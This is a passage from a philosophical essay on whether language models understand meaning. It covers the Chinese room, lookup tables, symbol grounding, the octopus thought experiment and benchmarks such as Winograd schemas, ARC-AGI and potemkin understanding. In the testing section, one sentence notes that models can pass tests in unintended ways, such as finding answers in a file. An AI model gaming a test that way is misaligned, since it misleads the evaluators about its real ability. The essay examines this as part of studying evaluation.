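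Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" could mean two things. A pocket calculator is equivalent to a person at producing answers to sums, but not at producing the conscious thoughts that go with them. The artificial stomach is equivalent in the stronger sense, because it digests, but Kurzweil hadn't shown that a program could be equivalent to a brain in that sense. Searle also denied that the time needed made any difference. He claimed that even billions of steps wouldn't add up to meaning, which didn't depend on a man being able to carry them out. He argued that if the man can't get from the symbols to what they mean, the whole computer can't either.

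The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, took Kurzweil's side. He guessed that a person in the room would need 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He thought the understanding was in the changing pattern of symbols on the mountain of paper, and that Searle couldn't accept that patterns have real meaning. He wrote that computer scientists take this for granted, because the same kind of memory pattern can be a number one day and a piece of text or sound the next. He suggested that a machine could have experience of its own, and not just in the eyes of observers, by attributing beliefs and feelings to itself as it does to others.

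Moravec's example of a pattern that is a number one day and a sound the next can count against him, since the pattern seems to get its meaning from how people use it. He also accepted that, on his view, even the particles in a rock could have thoughts under some very complicated interpretation. Many would reject this, but he answered that nobody could work out such an interpretation in practice, so these minds would never affect us.

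The two main opponents were closer on computing power than their tone suggests. Neither thought that more of it would be enough by itself to produce meaning. They disagreed about whether the right organisation would be enough, and no increase in speed could settle that.

### Could speed make the difference?

Searle's critics could still say that the room misleads us because it is so slow. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this kind of point in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) with an example from physics. In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic had objected that waving a magnet in a dark room makes electromagnetic waves but leaves the room pitch-black, so such waves can't be enough for light.

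The objection fails because the man's hand is too slow, by a factor of about $10^{15}$, to make visible light. His waves are the same kind as light but far too long and weak for human eyes to detect. The Churchlands concluded that the Chinese room's apparent lack of meaning is equally poor evidence about whether symbol manipulation could produce meaning. They thought Searle had assumed what he needed to prove when he said that syntax isn't enough for semantics.

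This example supports less than it may seem to. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and they doubted that rule-following programs would ever think, because such programs did badly at tasks that brains do easily. In their example, the slow waves are already light, and speed brings them into the range we can see. If understanding worked the same way, a slow room would already have some, and a faster one would make it easier to notice.

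According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond isn't intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, denied that slowness rules out thought. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett seems right about practical intelligence, since advice on an eviction is useless after the hearing, but the person who gave the advice may still have understood the problem.

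Searle rejected the comparison with light. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physics explains how they produce all the known properties of light. Symbols, considered only as symbols, have no effect except to trigger the program's next step. They also have no fixed meaning. The man in the room could decide that the Chinese symbols stood for chess moves, while someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions.

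Critics answer that a program running on a computer is more than a set of abstract symbols. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false, since someone with the ingredients and an oven can make a cake by following a recipe. A running program likewise determines which physical states of the machine cause which others. Searle replied that if those physical processes produce understanding, the program alone doesn't, and strong AI is still false. That is fair, but a computer could still understand if what matters about the brain is how its states cause one another. Searle thought the brain's biology might matter too, and neither side could show which features of the brain mattered.

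The Churchlands had more hope for neural networks, which they thought escaped Searle's argument because such networks don't work by following rules for symbols. If so, language models might escape it too, since they are neural networks. Searle replied that any computation a network does in parallel can also run one step at a time, so the man in the room could do it. He also imagined a gym full of English speakers, each doing the job of one part of a network. The Churchlands calculated that a full copy of a brain would take at least $10^{14}$ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, and believed that such a system probably would think. Searle seems right that changing to a neural network doesn't avoid his argument, because a person with enough time could do a language model's arithmetic on paper without learning what an eviction is.

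### The giant lookup table

Some critics say that Searle's room is plausible only because we picture a very simple program, such as one that looks up each reply in a table like the one Moore considered. For messages of $n$ words from a vocabulary of 10,000, that table needs

$$10{,}000^{n} = 10^{4n}$$

entries, which gives the $10^{400}$ for 100 words. With one entry for each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, the universe would already be full at 20 words. Even if we left out the nonsense, and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be $10^{100}$ exchanges of 100 words.

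Faster growth in computing wouldn't help much either. Each extra word makes the table 10,000 times bigger, so storage would have to double more than 13 times to hold it. If storage doubled every two years, each additional word would take about 27 years.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a table of this kind to argue against behavioural tests of intelligence. The most famous of these is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block didn't want to rely on judges, because they are easy to fool. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to his program, which imitated a psychiatrist with a few keyword tricks. Block therefore considered a stricter standard, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence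 of remarks.

His machine meets this standard for a conversation of fixed length. As *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains, there are only finitely many sensible ways to open such a conversation and finitely many sensible replies at each step, so the machine could in principle store them all. Block thought it would have no intelligence, and that intelligence therefore depends partly on how a system produces its replies. He didn't think an intelligent system had to work as people do, and said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent because their minds processed information differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what matters, not its inner processes.

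Nobody could build Block's machine, but that doesn't rescue the behavioural definition, since a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too.

### What a program of feasible size must contain

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an argument made by Searle's critics. They agree that a lookup table wouldn't understand, but say it would be too large to exist. To explain how a compact, efficient program could hold the same conversations, they argue, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, much as a mind does.

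The argument depends on how fast the required computing resources grow. If the resources a program needs rise with the square of a conversation's length, a conversation twice as long needs four times as much. A table grows exponentially with the length, so going from 100 words to 200 takes it from $10^{400}$ entries to $10^{800}$. A program can avoid that growth only if it uses regularities, such as the fact that a deadline works the same way whoever the tenant is. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that a man couldn't work an exponentially large table, and that a room that replies too slowly wouldn't fool anyone.

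The argument confirms that a system that converses well must have some inner structure, which is why greater computing power doesn't just produce a bigger table. Brute force can still do a great deal on narrower tasks. Deep Blue played chess well using a huge search and a scoring rule, and a system could pass a short, fixed test by storing the answers.

A program's inner structure may not be what understanding requires. The program might be much smaller than a lookup table because it tracks who owes what to whom, or because it tracks how letters about debt usually go. Even if it tracks the debts, Searle could say that a man following the program would know no more Chinese than before, because his argument never required the rule book to be a table.

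Aaronson finds the critics' reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. If it were correct, a table and a compact program could behave identically, and the program would be sentient *because* it was compact, which would be a strange thing for sentience to depend on. A more modest version avoids this problem by treating small size as a sign that a program has some internal organisation, and any understanding would depend on what that organisation is. Aaronson himself used the table to make a more limited point. Since the table is finite, a computer could in principle pass any conversation test of fixed length, so anyone who says that no computer ever could has to argue that the program would need impossibly large resources.

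## Can a system that learns from text mean anything by its words?

A language model must have some compact inner structure to answer as well as it does, but that doesn't explain what connects its words to anything outside the text. The chatbot in the eviction example has read a great deal about landlords but has never dealt with one, so can it mean a landlord when it writes "landlord"?

### Harnad's dictionary

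In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols. Suppose you have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word you look up leads only to more symbols you can't read. Harnad thought this would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already spoke another language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts using their first language and what they knew about the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, which is closer to the position of a program that only handles symbols.

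Some words must therefore get their meaning in another way, probably through direct sensory experience, as *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) suggests. The paper examines how many words a person would need to learn this way before definitions could supply the rest. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad says people learn much more this way than the formal minimum. For example, someone alone on an island can find out which mushrooms are edible only by trial and error.

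Harnad's solution starts with perception. A system would keep copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, to compare one view with another. It would learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. It could then learn some words from descriptions, such as "a foal is a young horse". Harnad thought neural networks might be good at learning the features. But he didn't think it was enough to plug a camera into a program that handles symbols, because working out which things a symbol refers to is most of the problem.

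Harnad was criticising programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, whereas a language model works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the same difficulty arises for vectors. If the numbers for "eviction" relate the word only to other words, they don't connect it to any actual eviction.

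### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

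The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus does too, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus has no useful answer.

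"Climbing towards NLU" concludes that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, where form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. In the paper's thought experiment, an octopus intercepts two people's messages through an undersea cable but never sees the things they write about. More messages wouldn't teach it what the words mean. The paper makes the same point about a model that has seen all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but no program's inputs or outputs. It would be unfair to expect this model to run a program, because nothing in its training showed what programs do.

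This conclusion rests on a premise about speakers' intentions. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains the pairs of expressions and intents that go together. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. If a tenant asks "Could I stay until Friday?", the intent might be to get the landlord to delay the eviction. Intents concern things outside language, and a system that learns only from form receives the expressions but not the intents.

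Even if we accept this definition, text could still provide evidence about what speakers intend, since people often write about what they meant and how others misunderstood them. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) examines how much of a speaker's intended meaning a system could recover from utterances alone, and gives theorems about how well any representation of the text can capture that meaning. This is a better question than whether text teaches meaning at all, because it allows for the possibility that a system recovers only part of the meaning.

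Others reject the definition. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the argument works only if meaning depends on reference and speakers' intentions. On a rival theory, a concept's meaning is its role in inferences. If something is a dog, for example, we can infer that it is an animal. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this theory to language models, which pick up many such relations. Freire and colleagues doubt that the theory fits these models, because they think the inferences it describes draw on non-linguistic representations that models don't start with.

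Bender and Koller also predicted that a system like the octopus would fail a sensitive enough test. When they told GPT-2 about the bear in 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the example is out of date. The conclusion has held up better, because these chatbots have learned from more than form alone, and Bender and Koller had already accepted that examples of code with its expected outputs could teach a model some meaning. But they also suggested that if programs learned to translate accurately from text alone, accurate translation might not require understanding. If they can say this about any success, no performance could count against them, and the argument depends entirely on their definition of meaning.

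### Where aboutness comes from

A tenancy agreement has only derived intentionality, meaning that it is about something only because people interpret it that way. A tenant's fear of losing the flat seems to have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Harnad called derived meaning "parasitic" and original meaning "intrinsic". Most people in this dispute accept that a chatbot's words have at least derived meaning, but they disagree about whether a chatbot could have original meaning and whether it needs to.

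For Searle, original intentionality comes from the causal powers of brains, and a program has only what its users lend it.

Interpretationism, by contrast, is a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) summarise it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them and is rational. A good explanation is simple and predicts accurately in many situations, including ones that never came up. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. But when someone buys a coffee, "she wanted coffee" is far simpler than an account of her cells and predicts nearly as well. So on this view, we can say that people have desires and apples don't without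 knowing what either is made of or what it feels.

Freire and colleagues read Dennett more modestly. In his example, we can predict a chess program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen. They treat this as a useful strategy that implies nothing about whether the program really wants anything. On that reading, we could easily predict what a chatbot will do by attributing beliefs to it, even if it has none.

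The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains intentionality in terms of function. On her account, forms of words have functions, and some perform them by corresponding to how things are in the world, which is why they can be true or false. Freire and colleagues describe how another philosopher, Grindrod, applies this to language models. Grindrod argues that a model produces words using a correspondence between its internal states and the world, so its words have intentionality too. If a chatbot writes "Your landlord has served notice", the sentence is true if the landlord has done so and false otherwise. Freire and colleagues object that this doesn't show that the model intends anything by the sentence.

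According to causal and social theories of reference, which come from Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, people today can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, as Lederman and Mahowald report, infer that a language model can refer to him too if it belongs to our speech community. It is hard to say whether a model does belong, because it uses our words but didn't learn them as a child does, among people who pointed things out and corrected it.

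Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think language models are already connected to the world. The text they learn from refers to real things, so it links models to those things, much as our eyes and ears link us to them. If you tell ChatGPT what is in your bag of marbles, it learns about the marbles. Cappelen and Dever also think we should start from the fact that ChatGPT can tell us Paris is the capital of France, and fit our theories of reference to that. This is unlikely to persuade a sceptic. Nobody doubts that people can refer to Paris, but part of the dispute is whether ChatGPT *tells* us anything or only produces a sentence we can read. The causal link is a better argument, but it may not be enough, because a photocopied biography of Shakespeare is also causally linked to Shakespeare.

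### A name for something new

Lederman and Mahowald begin with photocopies, whose words have meaning only because people wrote the originals. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without knowing anything themselves. If she is right, a model's words can also have only derivative meaning, which they inherit from people through a causal chain. Basic meaning comes only from something with beliefs, desires and intentions.

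Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald don't think this refutes Gopnik. They imagine a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the name and the sentence structure both come from human writing. A program that picked single words at random might occasionally produce a sentence too, but they think it would mean no more than a sentence the wind happened to blow into the sand. Language models are more like the name-swapping program. They produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text.

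New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description seems to be of Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model can't have copied the name's reference from its training text.

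The case would be stronger if the thing being named were itself new. A model could draw a picture out of typed characters, name the parts and then describe the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this, but left others to find out how reliably. In the eviction example, suppose the chatbot draws up a six-month repayment plan, calls the most expensive month "the hump", and later suggests asking the landlord to move the hump to March. No human text contained that plan or used "the hump" for that part of it.

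Perhaps a name coined by a model gets its meaning from people in some other way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think human feedback matters most, because the people who rate a model's answers hold them to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and could probably coin names too. The developers' intentions might matter instead. A precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has thought of, because its maker meant the numbers to indicate temperatures. But suppose two teams built the same model, one to chat and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could produce a meaningful new name.

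The user might intend the new name, "Marion Starlight", to refer to whoever fits the description, in this case Robespierre. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to him if a random text generator, rather than a user, had produced the prompt. They find it more promising to say that readers supply the meaning, but a reader can make equally good sense of a sentence in the sand whether a person wrote it or the wind formed it.

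A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it would answer further questions about her. If interpretationism is true, the example is evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, and anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should treat it as some evidence. The model needn't be especially clever to have beliefs and desires, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

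Gopnik's supporters could also reply that the description given with "Marion Starlight" may settle whom the name refers to, since it was made of ordinary words that already had meanings. This would explain a lot, but something still has to make the name stand for whoever fits the description. When a person invents a name, we would normally say that their intention does this.

### Representations without stable goals

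In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) looked for beliefs and desires in a model's internal activity. They argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.

They think models do have representations. Drawing on studies of models' internal activity, they argue that a model's internal states:

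- carry information about the world;
- affect what the model writes;
- take part in familiar patterns of reasoning;
- have a structure that matches what they represent;
- came about through a process of selection, namely training.

The last condition matters to theories like Millikan's, which hold that a thing's function depends on what it was selected to do. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objections that models can't represent the world because they receive only text, learn only to predict words, or just memorise.

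They are much less sure about dispositions to act. To have desires, a model would need to behave consistently enough for goals to be the best explanation of what it does. Its behaviour in games suggests goal-directed planning, but they found the evidence inconclusive. If the chatbot urged the tenant to negotiate in one conversation and to refuse in the next, only because the wording changed, it would be hard to say what it wanted. They also leave out theories on which representation depends on felt experience, so someone who holds such a theory could accept all their evidence and still disagree.

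### The sceptics' answers in 2026

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that both critics and defenders are wrong to look for meaning inside the machine. Drawing on Wittgenstein and the philosopher Robert Brandom, Fenoglio holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Others can challenge the claim, ask for reasons and hold the speaker to it. When a person talks to a language model, only the person does any of this. People decide whether the output is correct and what to do with it, and they are responsible if it is wrong.

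On Fenoglio's view, for example, the landlord's AI agent promised Laura Mack nothing when it agreed to a later payment date, because it couldn't owe her anything. If anyone made her a promise, it was the people who used the agent to write to her. A more capable agent would have sounded more convincing but still couldn't have made a promise.

Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could prove a machine meets this standard, because the standard concerns the machine's place among people who hold one another to account. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a place. The argument is convincing about promises and responsibility, but less so about whether a system's words or thoughts are about anything. A toddler who says "want home" means something by it long before anyone would hold the toddler to a commitment. Fenoglio could answer that adults already correct and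 teach the toddler, though people also correct chatbots.

Other sceptics accept that a chatbot's words have meaning but deny that the chatbot means anything by them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the claim in its title, and observes that people sometimes say a word they didn't intend. If a tired housing adviser says "tenant" instead of "landlord", the word still means tenant. Words can therefore have a meaning their speaker didn't intend, and perhaps they can have meaning even when no speaker has anything in mind.

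Freire and colleagues describe a dispute about whether models have communicative intentions. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 lacked them because it had no goals of its own in communicating and couldn't take part in a shared purpose. Attah argues that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, since they choose among many things to say. Freire and colleagues doubt that having many options is enough. This seems right, since a shuffled pack of cards can end up in a huge number of orders without intending any of them.

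*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People connected words to the world by perceiving things, acting on them and reasoning with one another, and models work with the result. In this view, models can't add to that grounding, but they can lose some of it by making things up. "Marion Starlight" is a problem for the claim that they add nothing.

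### Images, tools and robot bodies

Many AI systems now do more than read and write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which ordinary program code runs a language model in a loop, so that the model can use tools, receive the results and select its next action. Some also process images.

This matters to Bender and Koller's argument, which is about learning from form alone. They allow that photos or records of how listeners reacted could teach meaning, as far as the data reveal what speakers intended. But the data have to be connected to the words, because a model given text and a separate set of unlabelled photos couldn't learn which word goes with which picture. A robot that people correct when it brings the wrong letter is much better placed to learn meaning, and the octopus example hardly applies to it. Harnad would also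 ask whether the robot had learned to pick out letters for itself.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that neither training on images nor looking up documents had closed the gap in systems documented up to early 2026. This is easy to accept for documents, which are more text, but less clear for images, because a model that learns from captioned photos does connect words to something besides other words.

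Giving a system cameras and microphones doesn't change Searle's argument because, as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts his view, they just supply "more Chinese". Fenoglio's argument doesn't change either, since a robot with a detailed model of the world still isn't answerable to anyone. Cappelen and Dever think text already connects a system to the world well enough. For an interpretationist, a system with a body or tools has more behaviour to explain, which could strengthen or weaken the case that it has beliefs and desires.

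### Where compute comes in

On several of these theories, more compute does not help ground a system's words. Searle thinks a program cannot have original intentionality, and Bender and Koller think meaning cannot be learned from linguistic form alone, however much of it there is. Fenoglio says explicitly that greater capability does not change this. On causal and social theories, a word's reference depends on its history and its community, and even a photocopier can pass that reference on.

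In Harnad's and Millikan's accounts, compute could matter indirectly. A system may need a lot of it to learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys, or to develop internal states that correspond to the world. But Harnad's system also needs senses, which more calculation on the same dictionary wouldn't provide.

Compute matters more under interpretationism than under the theories discussed so far, though only through its effect on behaviour. If extra training makes a model's behaviour so varied and consistent that beliefs and desires explain it best, then on this view the model has them, and no further condition applies.

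Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further than the interpretationists and argues that, wherever we can specify which answers are correct, meaning is just an arrangement of functions that produces them. Choi measures a system's "intelligence density" as

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log N}{C}$$

where $N$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and $C$ is the length of its full description. A system knows a subject if $N$ can grow without limit while $C$ stays the same. The method of long multiplication passes this test, while a multiplication table fails because larger numbers need more entries. Searle would say that this measures correct answers and leaves out what they mean. But even on Choi's account, a bigger model isn't automatically a better one. If a model doubled in size just to store 2,000 answers instead of 1,000, its intelligence density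 would fall by about 45%.

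## Which tests of comprehension have been tried, and what happened?

A model can pass a fixed test by storing the answers. Testing its understanding therefore requires questions that weren't in its training text, which are hard to find because that text includes much of the public internet, with past exams and their answer keys. Even new questions are inadequate if they contain surface cues, features that accompany the right answer without being the reason it is right. If the correct option in a housing-law quiz is always the longest, a model can get full marks by picking long options. A model can also succeed in ways the designers didn't intend, such as finding the answers in a file or, where a person does the judging, imitating understanding convincingly.

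### Two older tests that machines passed

In 1950, Turing proposed a test based on typed conversation to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that role, the rate fell to 36%. The model presumably understood just as much either way, so the test largely measured how well it played a role.

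The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a machine couldn't pass by pretending. His Winograd schemas, named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd, are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a pronoun refers to different things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar alone doesn't determine what "it" refers to, so Levesque expected a machine to need common sense about objects and containers.

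By 2019 several systems answered more than 90% of the schemas correctly. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which accepted that machines had passed the test but not that they had common sense. Developers had trained the systems on many similar problems, and some schemas contained surface cues. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, a model can choose the roof just because people write more often about repairing roofs than about repairing trees.

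### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to stop solvers from relying on memorisation by giving every ARC puzzle its own rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle the rule might be to fill in every closed shape, and in the next to continue a line until it hits a wall. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, calls the series ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

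ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how the foundation kept 100 tasks private to check whether a system had merely adapted to the public ones. Two people who tried the private tasks in the original version of the ARC-AGI test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more compute.

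ARC Prize then made the puzzles harder for machines while checking that people could still do them. At least two untrained members of the public solved each task in the new set, ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on it. By that December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model, 37.6%, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%. Systems that must run offline on limited hardware have improved almost as fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

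Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. Such a small model is unlikely to understand much outside the puzzles. A middling score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of general understanding, even when the system has worked out rules it never saw in training.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. Players must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that about 500 members of the public tried the games before launch and that people can solve all of them.

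Leading models could barely play at first, and the best score at launch was 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. Also in November, Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Faisal reports 81.2% in December.

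These scores come from a standard setup in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and it scored 99.9%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring an AGI era based on the higher figure.

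OpenAI had already argued that the standard setup was unfair. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply that setups made for the benchmark are off limits but general settings open to every customer are fair. This rule seems right. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so letting a model do the same isn't cheating. The lower score from the standard setup is still useful because it measures how well a model judges what is worth writing down.

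The way Astra played is better evidence of understanding than the score. It wrote itself a shorthand for where objects were, how they affected one another, and which moves to make and in what order. In a separate setup where it could write code, it began a maze game with a navigation program, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks a lot like building a causal model of an unfamiliar world. Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, so it didn't win by trying everything.

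Gary Marcus, who has long said that AI needs explicit models of the world, called the result impressive and felt vindicated by it. But he also says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life.

### Potemkin understanding

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is enough to test people's understanding but may not be enough for machines.

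People misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get haiku after haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Suppose $f^*$ is the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant example into valid and invalid, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

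$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

Any person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept, but this is guaranteed only for human ways of interpreting it. If a model can misunderstand haikus in a way no person would, it might answer the keystone questions correctly and still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

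To find out how common this is, they tested 7 models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. A correct definition served as the keystone, and models gave one 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concept by:

- classifying examples, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme;
- generating an example under constraints, such as a game with a particular equilibrium;
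- editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, such as completing a haiku with a part missing.

The potemkin rate measures how often a model fails at these tasks after defining the concept correctly. Suppose a model defines "haiku" correctly, then judges ten poems and gets three wrong. Its error rate is 0.3, but random guessing would get only half wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the figure to make guessing come out at 1:

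$$2 \times \frac{3}{10} = 0.6$$

The overall potemkin rate for classifying was 0.55, but this is double the error rate, so models got 27.5% of the examples wrong. The rates for generating and editing were both 0.40 and aren't doubled, so models failed 40% of the time on each. Models therefore did best at classifying, although it had the highest potemkin rate.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In a related test, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when it had to grade it.

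One objection is that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding. A student can recite the quadratic formula without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by requiring correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if a model answered ten more questions correctly. A model that got each question right 90% of the time would do this about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

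A more serious objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The framework depends on a comparison with people, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the tasks. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such errors. This is plausible for a simple rhyme, but less so for constructing a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which are outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Many economics students can define Pareto optimality and still get the exercise wrong. The study shows convincingly that a good definition from one of these models was weak evidence that the model could use the concept, but its case that people are so different is weaker.

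The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates shouldn't be applied to the systems of late 2026. o3-mini's much better consistency suggests that some of the failures were not permanent, although the model still had a high potemkin rate on the automated test.

### What someone else believes

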